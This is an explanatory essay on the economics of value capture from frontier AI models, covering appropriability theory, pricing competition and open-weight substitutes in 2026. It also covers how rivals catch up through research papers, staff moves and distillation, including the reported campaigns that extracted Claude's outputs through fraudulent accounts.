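# Returns to Owning Advanced AI: What Developers Can Keep and What Spreads to Others

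## What it means to capture the returns from an innovation

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, cost a great deal to build, and economists disagree about how much of their value the builders can keep. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that a business customer can switch model providers by changing a setting, and that cheap open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) limit what the leaders can charge. They think most of the gain goes to chip makers and to firms that work out how to use AI well, rather than to the developers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect a handful of large firms to dominate, because any competitor needs computing power, private data and other resources that those firms already control. Some people go further and expect AI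 to speed up AI research so that whoever leads pulls further ahead, a possibility that Garicano and Saa-Requejo do not rule out.

Everyone in this debate accepts that advanced AI is valuable. The dispute is about appropriability, which is how much of an innovation's value the innovator can keep, and diffusion, which is the spread of a capability and its gains beyond the firm that first developed it. Economists have studied both for decades, mostly in industries that make physical goods.

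### Why knowledge is hard to sell

The classic account is Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats invention as the production of knowledge. Without legal protection, the first buyer of that knowledge can reproduce it at little or no cost and resell it, which ends the inventor's monopoly. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

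The inventor could use the knowledge privately instead of selling it. Arrow thought this a weak alternative, since others may be better placed to exploit the knowledge. Using it productively also tends to reveal some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. The law can slow this spread but cannot stop it, because the boundaries of a piece of information are unclear. Arrow gives the example of a metal found to resist high heat. Another inventor who hears of this and tests chemically related metals is already using the discovery, and no workable patent system could charge everyone who benefits in that way.

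Even an inventor with perfect protection against copying would not always keep the whole gain from an invention. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making some good from *c* to *c′*, and the inventor can charge any royalty. No producer will pay more than *c* − *c′* per unit, because the old method is still available. If the saving is modest, the inventor charges the full saving, consumers go on paying *c*, and the inventor collects the whole gain. If the invention is radical, meaning the saving is very large, the inventor earns more by letting the price fall below *c* and selling a greater quantity, so consumers get part of the benefit even though no one has copied the invention.

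Low appropriability has benefits too. Arrow argues that once knowledge exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it for the cost of passing it on. But if knowledge is free, no one has a commercial reason to produce more of it. A market economy therefore does too little research and underuses the results.

### Who profits when copying is easy

Most innovators sell a product rather than a bare idea, and many of them still lose out to firms that arrive later. Royal Crown brought out the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once and took away its advantage. IBM's 1981 personal computer contained nothing very advanced but was a huge success. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, Teece explains such outcomes by ease of imitation, timing and complementary assets.

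Imitation is hard when the law protects the technology well, or when the know-how is tacit, meaning that people have to be shown it and can't learn it just by reading. Teece calls this a tight regime and gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example. Tight regimes are the exception. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, is an example of a loose regime, because anyone who has seen it can use it.

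Timing matters because early versions of a product compete on design. After some years of trial and error, the market settles on one design, and competition shifts to price and scale. A pioneer that committed too early may be stuck with the wrong design. De Havilland put its Comet jet airliner into service well before Boeing's 707 and could not switch to the better design when it emerged.

Complementary assets are what else a firm needs to profit from an innovation, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service. If they are generic, like most of the equipment for making running shoes, the innovator can rent them from whoever is cheapest. If they are specialised and few firms own them, those owners can bargain for a large share of the profit. Teece concludes that in the extreme case, where anyone can copy the innovation and incumbents have a complete monopoly over an asset it needs,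 the incumbents could take all the profit.

Teece's main example is EMI, a British company best known for records, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner, a machine that builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more complex than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing. EMI could not supply these and was slow to see that they were needed. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and General Electric began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. That year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover by Thorn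 Electrical Industries, and General Electric later acquired what remained of the business.

People draw different lessons from EMI's failure. Teece blames its lack of a service network and weak legal protection, and thinks a partnership with a company like Siemens might have saved it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo blame the race to stay ahead, because EMI put all its scanner revenue into it and had nothing left when the others caught up. Bad luck also played a part, since new US rules in 1977 made hospitals seek approval for expensive equipment and sharply shrank the market. The case illustrates how an innovator can lose, but it was picked because EMI lost, so it can't show how often innovators do.

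### What firms rely on

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers from 130 lines of manufacturing business. The managers rated ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The average scores were:

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
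| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |

Lead time, meaning being first and staying ahead for a while, beat patents for both products and processes. Secrecy beat patents only for processes, which makes sense because a firm can hide how it makes something but wants customers to see what it sells. Drugs were the big exception, with product patents scoring 6.5, compared with 3.4 in computers. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because a molecule is easy to define and an infringing copy is easy to spot, whereas two complex machines can do the same job in arguably different ways.

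Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used a more concrete question. In 1994 they asked 1,478 manufacturing laboratories what percentage of their recent innovations each method had effectively protected. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50 percent, and patents ranked last among the main methods. For processes, secrecy ranked clearly first. Among the 33 industries that could be matched with the earlier survey, the number in which secrecy ranked first or second for products rose from zero to 24. Cohen and colleagues did not know why it had risen. Managers who had decided against patenting an invention often worried that rivals could legally invent around the patent and that the application would disclose too much.

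These are managers' opinions about manufacturing, and they count innovations without weighting them by value, so a patent that protects one product in ten may protect the one that makes all the money. Still, the ranking fits AI fairly well. When customers can reach a model only over the internet, they see its answers, but its trained parameters stay on the developer's machines. That makes it more like a secret process than a scanner that a competitor can dismantle. Azoulay and colleagues also think AI developers get more protection from secrecy and hard-to-teach craft knowledge than from patents, though they expect that protection to weaken as engineers move between firms, much as Arrow would have predicted.

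### How much innovators keep

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation in the US nonfarm business economy since the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

Better technology must lead to either lower prices for buyers or higher profits for producers. Nordhaus used this to build a model of "Schumpeterian profits" (after the economist Joseph Schumpeter), which are profits above the normal return to investment and risk. The two most important quantities are the share of the social gain that the innovator captures in the first year, which Nordhaus put at 7 percent, and the rate at which the extra profit declines as patents lapse, rivals imitate and better products arrive, which he put at 20 percent a year. At that rate, the innovator's share falls to 5.6 percent in the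 second year and below 1 percent by the eleventh. Society keeps benefiting throughout, so the innovator's share over the life of the innovation is far below 7 percent.

The 2.2 percent figure leaves out the normal return on investment, so an innovator who keeps only that share of the surplus may still have done well. It is also an average over very different cases. Nobody can charge for improvements in weather forecasting that rest on public knowledge, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of what its drug is worth. Even a small share is a lot of money when the gain is large enough. If AI created $10 trillion of surplus, 2.2 percent would be $220 billion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries, and the broad finding held.

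Nordhaus also applied this analysis to the dot-com boom. If technology firms could have kept 90 percent of the surplus they were creating in the late 1990s, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. At the historical rate of capture, the increase would have been about $400 billion. Nordhaus suspected that investors had seen real innovation but overestimated how much of its value the companies could keep. AI may turn out differently, but a forecast that its developers will keep half of the value needs a reason why they would keep so much more than past innovators did.

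### The AI industry and the arithmetic of a lead

The AI industry has four layers. The bottom layer is chips, which companies such as Nvidia design and TSMC manufactures. Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, put them in data centres and rent out computing time. Model developers use that computing time to train models, and application companies turn the models into products for users such as lawyers and programmers. Azoulay and colleagues describe nearly the same layers, but place large datasets alongside the cloud. One firm can occupy several layers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a model, and ChatGPT, an application built on it. For a model developer, the other three layers are complementary assets in Teece's sense, and who controls them affects who gets paid.

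A model developer pays most of its costs before the first sale. It needs researchers, data and many chips. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices, in part to train its Llama 3 models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Running the trained model to answer requests, called inference, then uses chip time and electricity for each answer. Copying a model's parameters costs almost nothing, but unlike in Arrow's account, each use costs something, so the developer earns only the difference between the price of an answer and the cost of producing it.

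Put those pieces together with the finding that firms rely heavily on lead time, and a simple formula follows:

*return = (monthly margin × months of lead) − development cost*

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a margin of $200 million a month until a rival matches it, after which competition drives the margin to zero. With a four-month lead, the developer earns $800 million and loses $200 million overall. With an eight-month lead, it earns $1.6 billion and gains $600 million. It breaks even at five months. Each extra month of lead is worth $200 million, so that is the most the developer should pay to delay its rival by a month. Returns therefore depend heavily on the catch-up lag, the time rivals need to match the leader's capabilities.

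Assuming that the margin drops to zero is pessimistic, because some customers stay out of habit or because the developer also controls the application they use. If the developer keeps $50 million a month for a year after the rival arrives, that adds $600 million, and the four-month lead now makes a profit of $400 million. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the size of this remaining margin. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect it to be small because customers can switch, while Azoulay and colleagues expect control of complementary assets to keep it large. The formula also treats the model as a one-off. A developer that must start paying for the next model right away, as EMI did with its scanners, may show a return on each model but never have cash to distribute to its owners.

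### Value created, value captured and power

Discussions of the returns to AI often run together three quantities that can move separately.

The value a model creates is what it is worth to everyone minus what it costs to provide. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a piece of work, the developer charges $10, and running the model costs $4. Ignoring development costs, the model creates $96 of value. The customer keeps $90 of that as consumer surplus, the difference between what a customer would pay and what they do pay.

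The developer captures the other $6. If a rival forces the price down to $5, the developer captures only $1, though the value created is still $96. A developer can also capture more while creating almost no new value. If its model is only slightly better than a competitor's, it may take the competitor's customers and their $6 margins, and most of that gain is the competitor's loss. Economists call this business stealing.

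A developer can gain power from a model's capability without having any customers. It could keep the model private and use it to find weaknesses in other people's computer systems, or to do the research for its next model. Arrow doubted that private use would be worth much to an inventor, who usually lacks the means to exploit an idea widely. His reasoning applies less to a general-purpose model, which can do much of the skilled work its owner would otherwise have to hire people to do. The lead-time formula leaves out the value of private use because it counts only money from sales. The four-month lead that lost $200 million could still be worth having for a developer that used those months to get further ahead, or for a government that cared more about security than revenue.

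## How competition and cheaper substitutes limit prices

Competition reduces the profit margin that a developer's return depends on. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, each costing $2 a task to run, and both charge $10. If one drops its price to $9.90, it wins the other's customers and nearly doubles its profit. The other then does better by charging $9.80 than by losing all its customers. Each further cut is profitable for the developer that makes it until the price is close to $2, where another cut would lose money on every task. The money each developer spent on training doesn't stop the price from falling, because it is already spent whether or not the developer wins the next customer.

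The price can stop falling before it gets to $2. A seller that is short of chips has little reason to cut its price because it can't serve the customers a cut would bring. Customers may also stay with a more expensive provider because switching costs money. If moving software to another provider takes $10,000 of engineering time, and the software will run 100,000 tasks before anyone reconsiders the choice, the customer needs to save more than 10 cents a task to make the move worthwhile. The current provider can therefore charge up to 10 cents more per task than its rival and keep the business. If switching costs only $100, it can charge only a tenth of a cent more. Customers may still make an expensive move if the saving is large enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's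 Claude models to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

### What a better model adds to the price

Models are rarely equally good, and a better one can cost more. The limit is

*leader's highest price = follower's price + extra value of the leader's result*

If the follower charges $4 a task and the leader's result is worth $3 more to the customer, the leader can charge up to $7. Above that, the customer is better off with the follower, even if they would pay $100 rather than go without. If the follower improves and the quality gap halves, the most the leader can charge drops to $5.50. If each task costs the leader $3 to run, its margin falls from $4 to $2.50, even though its own model is as good as before.

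Competition also puts downward pressure on the follower's $4 price. When the follower is an open-weight model, any company with enough chips can host it, so the hosts all sell the same thing and compete the price down towards the cost of renting the chips.

The extra value also differs from one customer to the next. It may be nothing for sorting emails and $50 for checking a contract. A developer with one model and one price has to give up either the email customers or most of what the contract customers would pay, so it has good reason to sell a range of models. Anthropic's range runs from Fable at the top through Opus and Sonnet to Haiku, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as Sol, Terra and Luna. But a developer's own cheaper models are also substitutes that limit what it can charge for its best one.

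### Can customers really leave?

In May 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo made this kind of competition the first of their three theses. Earlier software companies often kept customers through network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. People stay on Facebook, for example, because their friends are there. Language models don't keep customers this way, because a customer's software sends in text and gets text back no matter who else uses the model. A business also keeps the data it uses to adapt a model. If the leading developers tacitly agreed to raise prices, many customers could switch to open-weight models.

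They compare the prices of MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax charges $1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and Anthropic charges $25. This shows that a cheap fallback exists, but it doesn't seem to limit prices much if the leader can still charge about 22 times as much. If the two models use similar numbers of tokens, customers who choose Opus must think its output is worth at least $23.85 more per million tokens. Testing whether the fallback restrains the leaders requires tracking how prices and usage change as the fallback improves.

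Google beat Microsoft in search without network effects, because more searches gave it better results, which brought in more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also consider whether AI developers could escape price competition in the same way. They doubt it for AI in general, because the most useful data sits on customers' servers and contracts usually forbid developers to train on it, but they accept that it might work for coding.

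Taboga thinks switching is harder than others suggest. A company that has built a coding tool into its work has set up permissions, connected other software, and written tests around how a particular model behaves. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, also need a supplier they can hold liable. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives customers access to many developers' models through one connection. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, handled about 80 percent of its tokens. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for them, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90 percent of their performance. Switching models on OpenRouter is technically very easy, so technical difficulty can't explain that premium. Quality, trust and the work of retesting are more likely explanations.

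OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 percent in the week of December 1, 2025 to 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. Once open models improved, customers moved most of their usage to them, despite whatever had kept them on closed models in 2025. But closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. If that share applies to the same week, customers were paying roughly ten times as much for a closed-model token as for an open one. These customers had chosen a service built for switching, so a large company with one main supplier may behave quite differently.

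### Price cuts in 2026

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent and did not change the price of Sol, its top model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency gains, including software work that lowered serving costs by 20 percent and experiments that made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. Together, those two gains would reduce costs by about 30 percent. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, so the rest of Luna's price cut could have come from those improvements, a lower profit margin, or both. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and to customers who had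 become much more interested in price.

OpenAI cut prices again with GPT-6. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported on September 22 that GPT-6 Luna would cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Luna's output price had presumably been $6 before the July cut, so it fell by about 92 percent in eight weeks. GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, down from $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By then OpenAI had a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and Sol had become its mid-priced model. OpenAI had held Sol's price while Sol was its best model, as one would expect if the quality gap were keeping the price up.

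Average prices also fell, though this can happen without any price cuts if buyers switch to cheaper models. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, tracks what US businesses pay for AI. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. In roughly the last month of that period, the share of tokens going to the top models (Opus, Fable and Sol) dropped from 53 to 45 percent. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune (2026) that this was a "crack in the AI thesis", meaning the thesis that businesses will keep spending more on the best models. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) reported that the average price fell another 21 percent in October.

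OpenRouter's average fell even faster, by 84 percent between early January and late November. Part of the drop comes from the spread of agents, which are programs that call a model many times to complete one task. An agent resends the earlier text at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have already stored. OpenRouter's customers paid nearly eight times as much for a new input token as for a stored one. An agent's average price per token can therefore be very low even when the whole job is expensive. A developer can also make a big price cut without changing its headline rates, by charging less for stored text. Park, writing for the trade site Forkast, reported that Anthropic cut that charge by 75 percent when it launched Fable 5.1 on September 1.

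YipitData, a market data firm, found that the prices large companies paid for AI models through cloud providers had not changed meaningfully between the start of 2026 and the middle of the year. These companies were moving towards the expensive models. When YipitData combined them with OpenRouter's customers, the average price had fallen by only 6 percent.

Ramp also doesn't think that open-weight or Chinese models caused the fall in its own figures. Only 6.4 percent of the businesses that bought AI used the platforms that offer these models, and those platforms sell closed models too. Ramp's customers were mostly switching to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This weakens the claim that open-weight models set the ceiling on prices but doesn't refute it, because a developer that fears losing customers may cut its prices before they leave. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American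 AI Labs* had found no visible damage to OpenAI's or Anthropic's adoption from Chinese models by July, and suggested this was why the American companies had not made broad price cuts, but OpenAI still cut prices that month. The simplest explanation is that developers were competing hard over routine work, and cheap open-weight models were one of several sources of pressure.

### The Chinese price war

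China had a fiercer price war earlier. 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, recounts how DeepSeek lowered its price to a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's in May 2024. Within about two weeks, ByteDance had advertised a model 99.3 percent cheaper than the industry norm, Alibaba had cut prices by 97 percent, and Baidu had made its main models free.

A company that offers a free model loses more money as more people use it. The big companies could bear these losses because cheap models brought customers to their cloud businesses, but startups could not, since some of them spent more to run a model than the big companies charged. In January 2025 one startup, 01.AI, gave up training very large models.

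Prices then rose. An August 2025 survey of 17 Chinese providers found that more than 70 percent were raising prices. In February 2026 Zhipu charged 67 to 100 percent more for its new GLM-5, and in July DeepSeek announced that its top model would cost double at peak hours. DeepSeek raised its output prices again on August 16, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

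These rises fit the theory. Competition between similar sellers pushes prices towards running cost, and if a price war takes them below it, they have to rise again once the weaker sellers give up. 心怡 compares the outcome to a commodity market in which the survivors earn thin profits. Peak-hour pricing also suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips, in which case it could charge whatever the keenest customers would pay. When a follower raises its price, the leaders can charge more too. If the follower's price goes from $4 to $6 and the quality gap is still worth $3, the most the leader can charge rises from $7 to $9.

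### Kimi K3, an open-weight model that wasn't cheap

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for output with its previous model, K2.6. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came close to the frontier at about one twenty-seventh of the output price of OpenAI's o1-preview.

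Prices per token can mislead, because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Taboga compared what it cost to run the whole Intelligence Index on each model:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of all tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
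| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3's output price was half of Sol's, but running the tests on it cost only 29 percent less. K3 generated about 132 million output tokens, compared with about 63 million for the median model in a wider comparison. At $15 per million tokens, that output accounted for about $1,980 of the $2,437 total cost. Artificial Analysis's own launch figures show a smaller cost gap, with K3 at $0.94 per task and Sol at $1.04. K3 was also the slowest model in the table.

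K3 has a lower list price than Opus 4.8, but it cost more per task in a test of longer work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the test, in which models work through large sets of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. K3 ranked second to Fable 5 and averaged $10.57 and 56 minutes a task. It took 83 rounds of work per task, compared with 50 for Sol.

K3 was a serious competitor, but it barely lowered the price of completing a task. Taboga describes it as an additional supplier at the existing price, and the shares of rival Chinese developers fell hardest after its release. For Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument, this means open weights don't guarantee a low price ceiling, because a good open-weight model can be priced for its quality like any other. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 a task, and K3's users paid 62 cents more for better results.

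Moonshot also had little to gain from charging less. Within days of the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. Now that the weights are public, other companies can host K3 and undercut Moonshot, but a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a lot of hardware. Anthropic responded to K3 within days by releasing Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Intelligence Index.

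### When buyers pay for the best model

The cost of a completed task depends on how often the model fails as well as on the price of its tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates this cost as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. The buyer also bears the cost of finding and fixing each failure, which can matter more than the price of the model.

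Suppose a cheap model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while a better one succeeds 95 percent of the time. The cheap model averages two attempts per finished task, including one failure. If each failure costs 10 cents to catch, a finished task costs $2.10, and the better model is worth up to about $2 an attempt. If each failure takes $20 of an employee's time, a finished task costs $22 with the cheap model, and the better one is worth almost $20 an attempt. The higher cost of failure alone raises the better model's worth from about twice the cheap model's price to nearly twenty times.

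Long tasks have a similar effect because errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 percent a step, the chance is 61 percent. This calculation exaggerates the problem because real models can notice and fix some of their errors, but a small advantage on each step can still become a large one over a whole project. The advantage disappears on tasks that both models can do easily or that neither can do. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best closed models stood out mainly on tasks that take a person about eight to twelve hours. That range moves up as models improve, so a leader can charge a premium for a given task only until the followers can do it as well.

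Spending data broadly fit this. Vercel (2026), whose gateway passes requests to many developers' models, found that Anthropic took 61 percent of all spending in June, and at least 72 percent in coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes have serious consequences. It also found that Anthropic's average price per token was 4.4 times the average across all other developers in July, up from 3.4 times in June. Meanwhile, cheap open-weight models grew to more than a third of the gateway's volume without bringing Anthropic's prices down to their level.

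Many buyers have a limit on what they will pay, and Fable 5 seems to have reached it. It was the best model on the market and cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. These businesses were more technical than average, so Fable 5's share among all businesses was probably even lower. Most buyers apparently decided that the next model down was good enough.

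In Kharazian's October figures, the top models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7 to 69.5 percent, but that group includes Sol, whose newest version was by then mid-priced. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service grew much faster, from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects that kind of work to go to cheaper, faster models. If so, the premium for the best models still depends heavily on software engineering.

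## How rivals copy capabilities and how long it takes them

A developer's premium lasts only until rivals catch up, which they can do without rediscovering everything the leader knows. They can read its papers, hire its staff and study its products, and sometimes just knowing that something has worked helps them.

### Papers, staff and news

Research papers describe methods but usually leave out the training data, exact settings and failed experiments. Followers also need their own chips to use the methods. Leaders benefit from followers' papers too. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. Richer developers could use both. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that papers do less to help followers catch up when leaders can use the same methods. If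 a new method doubles everyone's efficiency, a developer with ten times the computing power still has a tenfold advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Staff who move to a rival take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. They can't lawfully take code or trained parameters, and they lose access to their former employer's computing budget. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the leading companies also hire from the others and pay more. By Epoch AI's figures, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

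Once rivals learn that something works, they know where to put their effort. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because many people thought no one could run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in 1954. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests in January 2025. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases the followers knew that a method existed but still had to work it out themselves.

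Even a follower that learned the leader's methods on the day of a release would need time to apply them. Epoch AI treats three months as a plausible length for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copied knowledge hasn't replaced their own research.

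### Open weights and theft

Anyone with enough hardware can use the full capabilities of a model whose weights are open. They can also study the model and train it further, but they don't get the means to build the next one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. The best models of 2026 were closed, so open weights mostly spread followers' work to other followers. That still matters to the leaders, because once one follower has caught up and published its weights, many companies can sell the model.

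A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the same model as the leader, so the catch-up lag for that model would drop to zero. The thief would still need chips to run it and might find it hard to sell openly. Stolen training code and research notes would be less useful than weights at first, but more useful for building later models.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A rival can do the same with a model it doesn't own, as long as it can send that model questions.

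The rival writes a large number of prompts, collects the teacher's answers and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. For an answer of *n* tokens, training reduces the quantity

*loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)*

where *p₁* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first token, *p₂* the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. A lower loss means that the student has become more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A developer that owns both models can go further and match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the token the teacher chose, which carries less information, and Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this kind of training.

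A follower can collect more than answers from a leading model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could lie behind a finished answer. A model trained on such text can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Followers can also have the leading model write tens of thousands of new tasks for their own model to practise on.

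Copying is cheap because the leader has already found what works. If the follower's model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from. If the leader's model solves the same problem half the time, the follower can get a correct solution from it in about two requests. The follower also avoids many of the experiments that take up most of AI developers' computing budgets.

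Distilling a model takes little text by the industry's standards. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Claude. At $25 per million output tokens, which Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, those quantities would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million.

How much computing power developers save by training on another model's outputs is less clear. When DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the saving was several-fold on graduate-level science questions and far larger on mathematics problems. Over a broad range of tests, Epoch AI finds weak evidence for a several-fold saving. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, doubts that this saving makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

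### Why a copy can match the tests and still be worse

The Qwen experiment also shows that copying can be uneven. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The student with 7 billion scored 92.8 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3 percent, but only 49.1 percent on the science questions, against 71.5. Testing only the mathematics would have made the copy look nearly perfect. A small model has less room for facts, and facts matter more in science questions than in competition mathematics.

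What a follower can copy also depends on the prompts it sends the teacher. A million coding questions will produce a student model that codes well but has learned little about how the teacher handles a tax dispute. If the prompts resemble well-known tests, the student's scores rise more than its general ability does. Skill at long tasks is even harder to copy, because a student trained only on the teacher's successful work gets little practice at noticing and fixing its own mistakes. Followers therefore still need to run reinforcement learning themselves, with their own chips and practice environments.

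Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar benchmark scores. This is one person's judgement about qualities that Lambert says benchmarks don't capture well, but it fits with customers being willing to pay much more for closed models.

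### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, from about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were Claude's most valuable skills, which are coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

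Anthropic's September disclosure had much larger numbers and named seven developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures for five of them. They cover different periods, so the last column converts them to a daily average:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
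| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the February total for all three developers. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

In a joint advisory on September 8, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government probably knew, and they called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

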